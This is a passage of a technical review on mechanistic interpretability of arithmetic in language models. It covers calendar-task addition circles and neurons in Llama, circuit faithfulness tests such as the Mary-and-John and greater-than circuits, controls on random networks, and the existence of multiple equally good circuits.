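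The hidden sum was often right even when the final answer was wrong. "Twenty months after October" requires 20 + 10 = 30, which corresponds to June. On months questions that the model answered incorrectly, 63% of patches into addition prompts produced the correct sum. Many errors must therefore arise when the model converts the sum into a month. A measure of circuit use such as de Varda and colleagues' would probably miss these errors.

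Weekdays don't map onto numbers as neatly. Patching them into addition gave sums that were 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5. In a later experiment, the researchers got the best results by counting Saturday as 0, and they say they have no good explanation for this. The two numberings may be equivalent, because if Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and the later experiment used only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, on which 10 and 0 are the same point.

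### Steering with probes trained on sums

The later experiment tested whether the circles affect the answers. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on "a+b=" prompts to read the sum's position on each circle, then used the probes' directions to change the model's state on calendar questions. For "What is four months after March?", the sum is 7. Moving it to 6 on every circle should change the answer from July to June.

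For each period $T$, the new state places the sum at the angle of the chosen number $n'$:

$$\left(\alpha\, r_T \cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \alpha\, r_T \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

Here $r_T$ is the distance from the centre of the circle in the normal run, and $\alpha$ scales it. At $\alpha = 1$ the sum would move round the circle without moving outwards.

Averaged over all questions in a task, the answers followed the chosen number in all four tasks. This is good evidence that directions found on sums in digits also matter for months, weekdays and hours. But the researchers had to set $\alpha$ to 10, which pushes the model far outside its normal range. Results also varied between single questions, with steering working for most numbers on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January". The circles at layer 18 probably don't carry everything that later layers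 use, and Goodfire describes the story as "compelling, but incomplete".

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in a training experiment in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They extended the months task to sums of 96, where Llama 3.1 8B gets 36.3% right, and trained a small set of added weights on sums up to 24. Ordinary training on correct answers raised accuracy to 71.9%. It also made the circles based on 10 more regular, while circles with other periods hardly changed.

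They then trained a second version without showing it any answers, rewarding it only for placing the starting month and the offset at the right points on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, which is hard to explain unless the circles play some part in how the model solves calendar questions.

But when Todd and colleagues copied the improved positions into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying random directions did no better. Copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the gain, so the training had also changed something outside the circles. The training may have improved the conversion from sums to months. That would fit the earlier finding that the model often had the right sum when it gave the wrong month, since more precise inputs wouldn't fix a faulty conversion.

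### Twenty-eight shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the neurons that write the sum. For each neuron in the layer 18 MLP, they measured how much of its output vector $d_i$ lies in the result subspace for a task:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} d_i \rVert}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above 0.4 for "a+b=". The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28, except one hours neuron. The researchers chose the threshold by eye, so the exact number has no special meaning.

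They then tested the 28 neurons by setting them to zero and, separately, setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero. The calendar figures cover offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 left in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
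| a + b | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Removing more than 14,000 other neurons does much less damage than removing these 28, so a general disturbance is an unlikely explanation. But all other layers stayed intact in both tests. Accuracy also remained well above chance without the 28, so other neurons can do part of the computation. When only the 28 remained, most of the new errors in "a+b=" came from large operands. The list is probably missing neurons for the larger circles.

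The neurons fall into groups by period. A neuron in the period-10 group that responds to a start at 06:00 also responds to one at 16:00, and its pattern looks much the same when the task uses months instead of hours. Each neuron in this type of MLP multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the offset. One such neuron multiplies a reading that is high for hours divisible by five by one that is high for offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on.

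The neurons compute the sum jointly. Each adds an arrow on its group's circle, with a length that depends on the neuron's activation, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points roughly to the right position. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-5 group points to 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. When the researchers set both neurons in the period-2 group to zero, probability shifted from the correct month to its neighbours, as one would expect if the model no longer had information about whether the sum was odd or even.

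Many of these neurons would count as modulo heuristics in Nikankin and colleagues' terms. The calendar study adds that such neurons can form an organised system, which the model also uses for tasks whose answers aren't numbers.

Feucht and colleagues repeated the test on six rewordings of the calendar questions:

| Reworded question | Normal | Only the 28 | The 28 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays: what day it will be | 95.2% | 97.6% | 50.0% |
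| Weekdays: a deadline | 40.8% | 40.8% | 22.4% |
| Months: a birthday | 50.8% | 51.5% | 34.1% |
| Months: a baby's due date | 18.8% | 27.1% | 13.2% |
| Hours: a flight | 39.5% | 20.3% | 23.0% |
| Hours: military time | 86.3% | 78.8% | 48.4% |

Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowers accuracy in every row. In the flight question, keeping only those 28 lowers accuracy just as much, so that wording seems to depend on other neurons in the layer as well. Accuracy also varies greatly before any intervention. Even when tasks share addition neurons, the model may fail to get the right numbers to them or to use their output.

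### Why a calendar question is a harder test than a reworded sum

"6+8=" and "six months after August" share neurons even though their answers, 14 and "February", differ. Copying the result of these neurons from the months question into an addition prompt favours 14 rather than "February", so the neurons do more than prepare the output. In contrast, "42+20=" and "The sum of 42 and 20 is" may share late neurons simply because the model has to output 62 for both.

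The model could also have solved the calendar task by moving round a circle of twelve months, which gives the same correct answers, so the task did not require it to reuse addition. Patching can distinguish the two methods because 3 and 15 should remain distinct only if the model adds. With a reworded sum, researchers usually have no rival method in mind that leads to such a clear prediction.

The months and weekdays questions also express the offset in words, as in "six months", so the neurons that add digits can take number words as input, at least for small numbers.

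These results don't show that the tasks share every step from prompt to answer. Turning August into 8 requires knowledge that "6+8=" doesn't, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. They also tested no ordinary word problems, so it is unknown whether the same 28 neurons do the addition in a problem about John's and Jane's cookies. The results come from one model. The cross-task patches succeeded often enough to rule out chance but failed in many cases, so other mechanisms could contribute.

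### Sums that ordinary text only implies

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, the mechanism for addition is also active in text that, unlike calendar questions, doesn't ask for a calculation. Researchers used a substitute network to trace how the model solves "36+59=". The network's units, called features, are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. One feature responds when the model has to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It promotes answers ending in 5, while other features estimate the size of the sum.

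The same feature is also active on a table of astronomical measurements and a list of academic references. In the table, earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so it should end at about minute 45. The reference list cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the volume's year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, although the text contains neither 1959 nor an instruction to add.

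In the journal example, suppressing the feature changed later features for the sum, and through them the predicted year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit, 8, is correct for the substituted sum, so the feature does more than respond to numbers in general.

Addition features can also supply an intermediate result. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to answer 9, but they also contribute to the multiplication that gives 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help the model output 27 rather than 9.

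These examples cover a much wider range of text than the calendar study does, but the researchers picked them individually, so they don't show how often the model uses this feature when a text implies a sum. How the model recognises that it should add 36 to 1959 remains unexplained.

### Subtraction, other models and other tokenisers

Addition may share fewer neurons with subtraction than with calendar tasks, although subtraction is more obviously related to it. In their study of digit positions, Baeumel and colleagues looked for the neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activity best distinguishes digit calculations, such as 7 + 1, from each other. Among the top 100 neurons per layer, addition and subtraction shared 19% for the units, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. Two random lists would share less than 1%, but most of the top neurons still differ between the two operations.

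Nikankin and colleagues found a higher overlap between operators, 54%, probably because they chose neurons by their effect on the answer. Their lists may therefore include more neurons that promote a result regardless of how the model reached it.

Subtraction seems to have the same kind of organisation as addition, though most of the neurons differ. When Baeumel and colleagues copied one digit group from one subtraction into another, only the intended digit changed in 49% of cases for the units, 19.5% for the tens and 51% for the hundreds. Across both operations, the rates were 44–64% in OLMo 2 7B but 7.5–33.5% in Llama 3 70B.

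They also tested whether a digit group passes on a carry. The target was 347 + 231 = 578, and the donor was 347 + 415 = 762, which has a carry from the units to the tens. Copying only the units group from the donor to the target could give 572, or 582 if the carry came with it. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582. The carry must therefore come from elsewhere, which also fits addition on a circle with period 10, where a sum past 9 wraps around to 0.

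The neuron groups are different in Gemma 2 9B, which writes its answers one digit at a time. Before the first digit of a three-digit answer, the hundreds group takes up 70–90% of the neurons in each late MLP. A sizeable tens group appears in layers 28–31 and then shrinks, and there is no units group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model computes the digit it is about to write and checks the next digit for a possible carry. Copying the hundreds group changes the first digit very reliably, but they concede that this is almost trivial when the group contains most of the MLP. Digit-based processing thus occurs with both types of tokeniser, but the neuron groups found in Llama would not reliably predict those in Gemma.

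Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found the same for Fourier features. They used distributed alignment search on Gemma 4 12B, which reads text and images and also writes digit by digit. For each operation and type of input, they learned a subspace of 22 directions near the end of the network that controls the answer. The 11 directions in this subspace that best matched Fourier features accounted for only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. The circles may therefore be central to the calendar results in Llama but not the main way other models handle numbers.

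The subspaces carried over well between operations. When Juan and colleagues used the subspace learned on additions to swap values between subtractions, or vice versa, they recovered 77.3% of the effect of the task's own subspace. They recovered only 53.2% when they kept the operation the same and transferred the subspace between text and images. Rotating and rescaling the values raised this to 91.4%, which suggests that numbers have the same arrangement in text and images but lie along different directions.

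This is compatible with the low overlap between neurons for addition and subtraction. A model might use different neurons to compute 17 + 35 and 91 − 39 but store the result, 52, in the same place. However, the comparison is between different models, and Juan and colleagues measured the result shortly before output, so their figure provides little information about the earlier calculation.

Testing calendar questions that count backwards would connect these findings. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward steps and leave questions such as "What month is four months before July?" for later work. Llama 3.1 8B might use the same 28 neurons for that question, perhaps by computing 7 + 8 = 15 and converting 15 to March. It might instead subtract 4 from 7 using a largely separate set of neurons. Patching the result into an addition prompt would help distinguish these methods, since the first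 should produce 15 and the second 3.

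## Prompts built to defeat the mechanism, and prompts with no meaning

Two accounts of Llama 3.1 8B both fit calendar questions that count forwards, but they imply different hidden numbers for a question that counts backwards, so that question can help distinguish them. Claims about circuits can be tested in the same way. A claim that a circuit runs a particular algorithm also implies, usually without stating it, which prompts should make the circuit fail and which should leave it inactive. Those prompts test the claim more strictly than additional sums that the model gets right.

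### Doubling the names

The clearest example comes from outside arithmetic, in the Mary-and-John task ("When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to"). Researchers mapped GPT-2 small's circuit for this task by hand and described a three-step algorithm that finds the names, removes any name that appears twice, and outputs the remaining name.

The algorithm works only if exactly one name is repeated, so *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests prompts that repeat both. One version inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink. A second version also has Mary sit on a bench, so her name appears three times. The right answer is still Mary, but the algorithm has no way to find it.

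GPT-2 small usually produces the right name anyway. When both names are repeated, Mary gets about 89% of the two names' combined probability, and the circuit does even better. In the table, each score is the logit for Mary minus the logit for John, and faithfulness is the circuit's score divided by the model's.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only John repeated | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
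| Both names repeated | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

A circuit that should fail on these prompts beats the whole model, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The circuit normally works like this:

1. At a repeated name, some attention heads detect that the name has appeared before.
2. At the final token, inhibition heads pick up this signal and attend to the repeated name.
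3. The inhibition heads steer a last group of heads away from that name.
4. The last group copies the other name to the output.

The original search used only prompts in which John was the repeated name. On those prompts, only the second "John" had much influence on the detecting heads, so the circuit includes connections to those heads only from that token. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, which erases the signal from the second "Mary" on the new prompts.

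The full model detects both repetitions. One of its inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second John and the second Mary, which weakens the preference for Mary. In the isolated circuit, the same head attends to John more than twice as strongly as to Mary. The ablation has removed the main signal that suppresses Mary, so the isolated circuit, unlike the full model, predicts Mary nearly every time.

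Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, with ten extra connections from the second Mary and another ten from the third. Faithfulness was now 0.765 with both names doubled and 0.778 with three Marys. The three-Mary score is much closer to 1 than the earlier 2.586, but the doubled-name score is only slightly closer than the earlier 1.285. Patching gives better evidence for the extra connections, because it shows that signals from the second Mary reach the inhibition heads through the same heads as signals from the second John.

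The list of heads therefore carries over to the new prompts, but the three-step algorithm does not, because removing every repeated name would leave nothing to output. GPT-2's output seems to depend partly on word order, since the model does better when Mary is the first name in the prompt, and one early head attends mostly to whichever name came first.

A circuit found on "42+20=" could produce the same illusion. Suppose the prompt is a story about John's 42 cookies, Jane's 20 cookies and 15 apples, followed by a question about the total number of cookies. The apples might cause the full model to answer incorrectly. If the circuit has connections for only two operands, the ablation could average out the information about the apples, and the circuit would look better than the model at ignoring irrelevant numbers.

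### A circuit that runs when it should not

A mechanism can also run on prompts where it gives the wrong answer. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found early examples, again in GPT-2 small. Their prompts were sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. In the circuit they found, attention heads copy the start year to the final token, and the last four MLPs raise the probability of later years.

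The full model gave valid end years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. To test the circuit, the researchers fed everything outside it activations from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. The difference was still 72.7 points. They then tried other prompts (YY stands for the last two digits of the first number):

| Prompt | What GPT-2 favours | Role of the circuit |
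|---|---|---|
| An event started in 17YY and ended in 17… | larger numbers, correctly | recovers 98.8% of performance |
| A price ranges from $17YY to $17… | larger numbers, correctly | recovers 88.9% |
| A rising list of years | larger numbers, correctly | recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% with one more MLP and two more heads |
| An event ended in 17YY and started in 17… | larger numbers, wrongly | GPT-2 uses the same circuit |
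| An event lasted from 7YY BC to the year 7… | larger numbers, wrongly | GPT-2 uses the same circuit |
| "17YY is smaller than 17…" | YY again | GPT-2 uses other heads and MLPs |

The two misfires are the most informative about what activates the circuit. Swapping "started" and "ended" reverses what the sentence requires but keeps its structure, and GPT-2 still favours later years. Adding "BC" has the same effect. In the last row, the circuit could have produced a correct answer, but the model doesn't use it. The circuit therefore responds to more than one template, but not to every prompt that requires a larger number.

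The misfires also support the circuit as an explanation, because the same parts account for both the model's errors and its successes. But Hanna and colleagues give no recovery figures for the misfires and describe this analysis as primarily qualitative. Nainani and colleagues criticize the prompt variants in this study and in Stolfo and colleagues' work on arithmetic for the same reason.

The greater-than study is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns one small model from 2019. Hanna's later work with Pezzelle and Belinkov measured transfer between tasks by running one task's circuit on another. The greater-than study also found that ten neurons in one MLP together roughly compute greater-than, though none of them could do so alone. Nikankin and colleagues later described addition in Llama 3 8B in much the same way.

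A simple prompt could test whether the addition mechanism misfires. "Together John and Jane have 42 cookies. John has 20. Jane has" requires subtraction, but it contains "together", which signals addition in the cookie story. If that word activates the addition mechanism, the probability of 62 should rise, and suppressing the neurons for sums should lower it again. The test could work even when the model correctly answers 22, because a smaller increase for 62 would still be visible in the logits.

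### Numbers beyond the trained range

An algorithm for addition should also work on numbers larger than those in the training data. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, approach this through a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. They may have been adding, or they may have been following a rule called "quus":

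$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All their past answers fit both addition and quus, and so would correct answers to more sums with small numbers. A problem like 68 + 57 distinguishes the two rules, because addition gives 125 and quus gives 5.

Barman and colleagues fine-tuned several language models to add numbers up to a fixed length, then tested them on longer numbers. They compared ordinary text with two aids. The first added numerical features to the number tokens and trained the model to encode information such as digit positions and carries. The second labelled each digit with its column.

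| Model | Longest operands in training | Method | Within range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | plain text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| | | number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | plain text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| | | number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| | | column labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | plain text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
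| | | number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The models had clearly learned something that works only within or near the trained range, but their way of adding may not be faulty. The column labels raise Qwen's accuracy on the longest sums from zero to 34.2% without giving a procedure for adding digits or carrying, so part of the difficulty is lining up the digits. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer operands test both whether a model can represent the numbers and whether it can add them.

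They also trained linear probes on Llama 3.2 1B, using operands up to 999, to read the last digit of the sum from the model's state just before the answer. The probe was right 12.7% of the time for the plain-text version, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. It was right 84.8% of the time for the version with number features, yet that version still failed on nearly all sums three or four digits beyond its range. So a model can have a readable last digit without having learned a general method. A readable digit may not be necessary for correct answers within the range either, since the plain-text version got 94.4% of those right. That version may encode the digit in a form a linear probe can't read, or compute it later.

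In another experiment, they gave models an explicit digit-by-digit rule and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but wrote every step correctly for only 24 of those. On 35-digit sums, it got 39 right. So even when the prompt states the rule, a correct sum is poor evidence that the model followed it.

The study uses behavioural tests and probes but does not search for circuits, and its fine-tuned models have at most seven billion parameters. Larger models may extend much further. The study still suggests a test for the mechanisms described earlier, because some of them imply a limited range. For example, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 contributes nothing to a result of 1,250. If a model relies on such neurons, its accuracy should fall where their ranges end, which researchers could check.

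### False and nonsensical examples

The closest evidence on meaningless arithmetic comes from prompts that pair a normal question with a damaged example. In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia 12B one solved example followed by a three-number problem, as in "1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 6 + 6 + 3 =". They kept only problems that the model solved with the example and failed without it, so accuracy with the intact example is 100%.

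They then altered the example. They also measured a patching effect by copying the first MLP's output at the example's result into a run without the example. A larger effect means a bigger shift towards the right answer.

| Example | Accuracy on the question | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1+3+4=8 | 100% | 3.16 |
| alpha+house+x=8 | 69.4% | – |
| 1+3+4=15 | 37.4% | 2.53 |
| 1+3+4=eight | 30.6% | 1.53 |
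| 1+3+4=fifteen | 29.2% | 1.38 |
| 1+3+4=x, or =beta | 0% | 0.71 |

Even a meaningless equation, with "alpha" and "house" as operands, preserves more than two thirds of the successes. Polyakov and colleagues conclude that a consistent format matters more than which symbols the example uses or whether it is true.

The accuracy figures support only part of this. Accuracy is only slightly higher after an example with a false result in the right format (37.4%) than after one with a true result in the wrong format (30.6%), and both reduce accuracy far more than nonsensical operands do. The patching effects differ more clearly between the two. But after an example with "=eight", the model often answered in the wrong format too. Some of those answers may have been the right sum written as a word, in which case the example changed the format of the answer but not the calculation.

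The 0% in the last row is also less striking than it looks, because the model fails all of these problems when it gets no example. An example ending in "beta" therefore helps no more than having no example.

Another experiment supports the idea that examples mainly convey the form of the answer. The researchers built a function vector from many prompts with examples and added it to prompts without any. On problems written in digits, this raised Pythia's accuracy from 48.6% to 64.3%, as much as a real example did. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 30.0% to 55.0%, about half the gain from a real example. Each vector averages over different operators, so it probably carries little information about which operation to perform.

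This matters when choosing a template, because Stolfo and colleagues included solved examples in their prompts and Nikankin and colleagues did not. If examples mainly signal that a number in digits should come next, the model could do the same calculation with or without them but use different parts to prepare the output.

### Four kinds of meaningless prompt

Polyakov and colleagues' questions were still ordinary sums. A direct test would make the question itself meaningless, then see which parts of the mechanism remain active. Three explanations of an apparently general addition circuit are worth separating:

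- It is a general adder, which combines whatever numbers reach it.
- It detects a template, and becomes active when a prompt looks like "A+B=", whether or not there is anything to add.
- It is an artefact of the method, so that the procedure would have produced a good score on almost anything.

Each makes different predictions for four kinds of input:

| Input | Example | General adder | Template detector | Artefact |
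|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words around real operands | "blick 42 dorf + snib 20 =" | favours 62 | inactive | the circuit scores well even if the full model doesn't favour 62 |
| Arithmetic frame around non-numbers | "blick+dorf=" | inactive | active, and favours numbers in general | the circuit scores well for whatever the model outputs |
| Shuffled words | "and sum 42 the 20 of is" | favours 62 | weaker the more the order changes | the circuit favours 62 but the full model does not |
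| Random tokens | "lamp Tue ; grav of" | inactive | inactive | the circuit still scores well |

The first and third kinds need a measure that doesn't depend on a right answer. One option keeps the words fixed and changes the numbers:

$$E(a,b) = \log P(a+b \mid a,b) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(a+b \mid a_j,b_j)$$

The first term is the log-probability of 62 when the prompt contains 42 and 20. The second is its average log-probability when the same words surround other pairs of numbers with different sums. If 62 has a probability of 0.04 in the first case and 0.01 in each of the others, $E$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. Subtracting the second term cancels any general tendency to predict 62. It would also help to calculate $E$ for 61 and 63, since a model that only estimates the answer's rough size would assign all three a higher probability.

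**Nonsense words.** This input needs a plus sign, because even a general adder may need a signal to add. A second version without the sign would test this. If 62 gains probability only when the sign is present, the mechanism combines an adder with a detector for the operation, which is more likely than an adder or a detector alone. The greater-than circuit seems to have a similar trigger.

**Non-numbers.** Prompts with nonsense words in place of numbers distinguish the two real mechanisms most clearly. Parts that signal that a number should come next may respond to "blick+dorf=" as strongly as to "42+20=". Neurons that respond to sums in a particular range should have no consistent preference. Single letters would be a poor choice because the model could read "c+d=" as algebra. Kisako and colleagues' writing-out task separates the frame from the calculation in a similar way, but with meaningful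 prompts.

**Shuffled words.** Addition gives the same result in either order, so a general adder should still work on shuffled prompts if both numbers reach the final token. Shuffled subtraction would be a useful contrast because the prompt no longer shows which number to subtract. This input could also reproduce the problem with the doubled names. If the averages outside the circuit come from correctly ordered prompts, they may restore the missing order, and the isolated circuit would then answer 62 even though the full model does not.

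Neither mechanism should do anything on random tokens, so they can be used to test the circuit search itself. Mamidanna and colleagues used random tokens only to build a baseline for real sums. The test would run the whole search on random prompts and score the resulting circuit in the usual way. If that circuit were as faithful as the addition circuit and overlapped heavily with it, much of the overlap between the circuits for digits and word problems could also come from parts the model uses for any text.

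### Convincing explanations of random networks

Another control for artefacts keeps the prompts but runs them on an untrained model with random weights. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested Pythia models this way on sentences like those about Mary and John. They proposed a simple algorithm that checks which of the two names the sentence repeats. When they swapped the result of that check between prompts, interchange accuracy reached 100%.

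Sutter and colleagues used a version of distributed alignment search that replaces the usual rotation with a small nonlinear neural network. Even a random model gives different prompts different activations, so a flexible enough map can do the task itself by learning to recognise the prompt and supply an activation that makes the model output the desired name. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, such a map exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task.

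Linear maps, which the arithmetic studies use, behaved much better. In the 410-million-parameter model, their interchange accuracy rose roughly as the model's accuracy did and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so a linear map may also learn part of the task.

In the main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but shared some names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely new names, even the flexible map failed on the random model, which showed that its earlier success there was an artefact. On the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly, and the linear map did fairly well.

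For arithmetic, this suggests keeping some numbers, as well as some pairs of prompts, out of the map's training data. That is impossible with only twelve months, but Feucht and colleagues' patches between months and sums serve a similar purpose. The researchers learned the subspace for each task separately, so a map that had only memorised month questions would not be expected to transfer 14 to an addition prompt.

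Even a perfect score on a trained network does not necessarily identify a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and individual circuits had several valid interpretations. Two algorithms also passed the interchange test with a perfect score, each at several places in the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that such exhaustive searches find many incompatible explanations in random networks too.

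That paper takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It recommends repeating every analysis on the same architecture with random weights, and describes even this as a minimal test. A narrower control randomises only part of the model.

In Llama 3 8B, researchers could keep the layers that bring the operands to the final token and randomise the MLPs after them. If a probe could still read 62, the probe itself would be adding the operands. The same control would test the heuristic types. Llama represents numbers partly as positions on circles, so a neuron with random weights might show stripes when its activation is plotted against the two operands, and an automatic procedure might label it a modulo neuron. Nikankin and colleagues' knockout results would be harder to reproduce with random neurons,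 because a random neuron's output vector would promote the answers that match its pattern only by chance.

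## What a failed transfer shows about an interpretability claim

Controls with random weights help show whether a circuit is real, but they don't explain why a real circuit might work on "A+B=" and fail on a story problem about cookies. The model might add differently in the two formats, but at least four other explanations also fit the failure.

| Explanation of the failure | Observation that would separate it from the others |
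|---|---|
| The model uses a different mechanism for stories | Circuits found on each format fail on the other under every reasonable ablation, and swapping a units digit or carry between formats doesn't have the predicted effect |
| The formats share a core but process the input differently | The late part of the circuit works on stories when the early layers run normally |
| The model can't solve the stories | The full model gets them wrong too |
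| The failure is an artefact of the ablation, the size threshold or the way the test matches tokens | It disappears with another replacement value, a larger circuit, or tokens matched by role ("first operand") instead of position |
| Several circuits work equally well on "A+B=", and the search returned one of them | Repeated searches on "A+B=" return circuits that score equally well there, and some of them also work on stories |

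The full model's accuracy is the easiest thing to check. Llama 3 8B solves nearly all the cookie problems, so a lack of ability can't explain why AF1 fails on them. It could explain a low score on the altered school problems, because Llama 3.1 8B gets most of those wrong.

Artefacts are harder to rule out, because an intervention can disturb parts of a system that it doesn't target. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. When researchers temporarily silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its singing suffers at once because the sudden change disrupts other circuits downstream. After permanent damage to the same region, its singing recovers. AF1's averages might disrupt later layers in a similar way, so a failed test is worth repeating with a different ablation.

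The choice of test can also hide a failed transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits in two ways. One kept only the connections the search had selected, and the other kept all outgoing connections from any component with at least one selected outgoing connection. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under the second, looser test. A circuit could therefore seem to transfer only because the test restores connections that the search had rejected.

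If both formats pass these checks, running each format's circuit on the other can reveal a real difference in mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues confirmed this with small models trained to copy a token from the prompt after one cue, and to ignore the prompt and answer from memory after another. Direct ablations showed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit search and transfer tests detected the difference in those six. A similar control for arithmetic could use a model trained to add numbers written as digits but to look up the sums of numbers written as words in a memorised table.

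For the cookie story, the evidence so far favours a shared core with different input processing. The late neurons that Naganna and colleagues studied work in stories as long as the early layers and attention stay intact, and AF1 alters both.

### Many circuits for one task

A search can return one of several good circuits even when the prompts stay the same. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that do the same task with different connections, mainly in GPT-2 and with the Mary-and-John task as their main example.

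They gave each connection $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$, which a function $\sigma$ turns into a value between 0 and 1. A higher value makes the search more likely to keep the connection. The search then minimises

$$\text{errors} + a\cdot\text{size} + b\cdot\text{leftover ability} + \frac{c}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Errors are the mistakes the circuit makes, size reflects how many connections it keeps, and leftover ability is how well the rest of the model does the task without the circuit. The sum penalises connections that already belong to $R$, a circuit from an earlier search. $|E|$ is the number of connections in the model, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the weight of each penalty. The researchers tested a circuit by setting every connection outside it to zero.

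| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks and subtasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model at the same time, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. When they remove A, all but 96 of B's connections remain, yet the model performs no better than guessing. Either B depends heavily on the 96 connections it shares with A, or the rest of the model interferes with it. In both cases, B isn't an independent mechanism that could take over from A in the full model.

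Repeating the search 20 times gave circuits that together contained 7,382 distinct connections. Only 11 of these appeared in every circuit, though 20 random circuits of this size would be very unlikely to share even one. Those 11 connections alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them, which form a single path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, produced it 86.7% of the time.

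Chen and colleagues barred the search from using those three connections. On a mixture of prompts in which the right answer was sometimes the first name and sometimes the second, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But when they searched on each name order separately, they found small, accurate circuits without the three connections.

The variety of prompts limits which arithmetic circuits can pass. Many circuits might be good enough for "A+B=", and only a few of them for stories as well. A search that uses only "A+B=" would not favour those few. Searching on both formats together would, although it could also join two separate mechanisms, as it did with sums and boxes.

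Ordinary search methods also give inconsistent results. ACDC, a standard method, removes connections one at a time. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it visited the attention heads within each layer, which should make no difference. The resulting circuits averaged 353 connections, but only 174 appeared in all of them.

### Are the alternatives equally faithful?

In these tests, a circuit is accurate if it gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in the prompt. It doesn't have to match anything else about the model's output, so two equally accurate circuits can differ in how faithful they are to the model.

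Chen and colleagues' own results provide evidence for this objection. Using another search method, they compared circuits trained only to choose the right answer with circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. On the Mary-and-John task, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.064 under the easier requirement and 0.340 under the stricter one. On a task involving Python documentation, the values were 0.109 and 0.344. The circuits trained under the stricter requirement are larger, but not by enough to explain the higher overlap.

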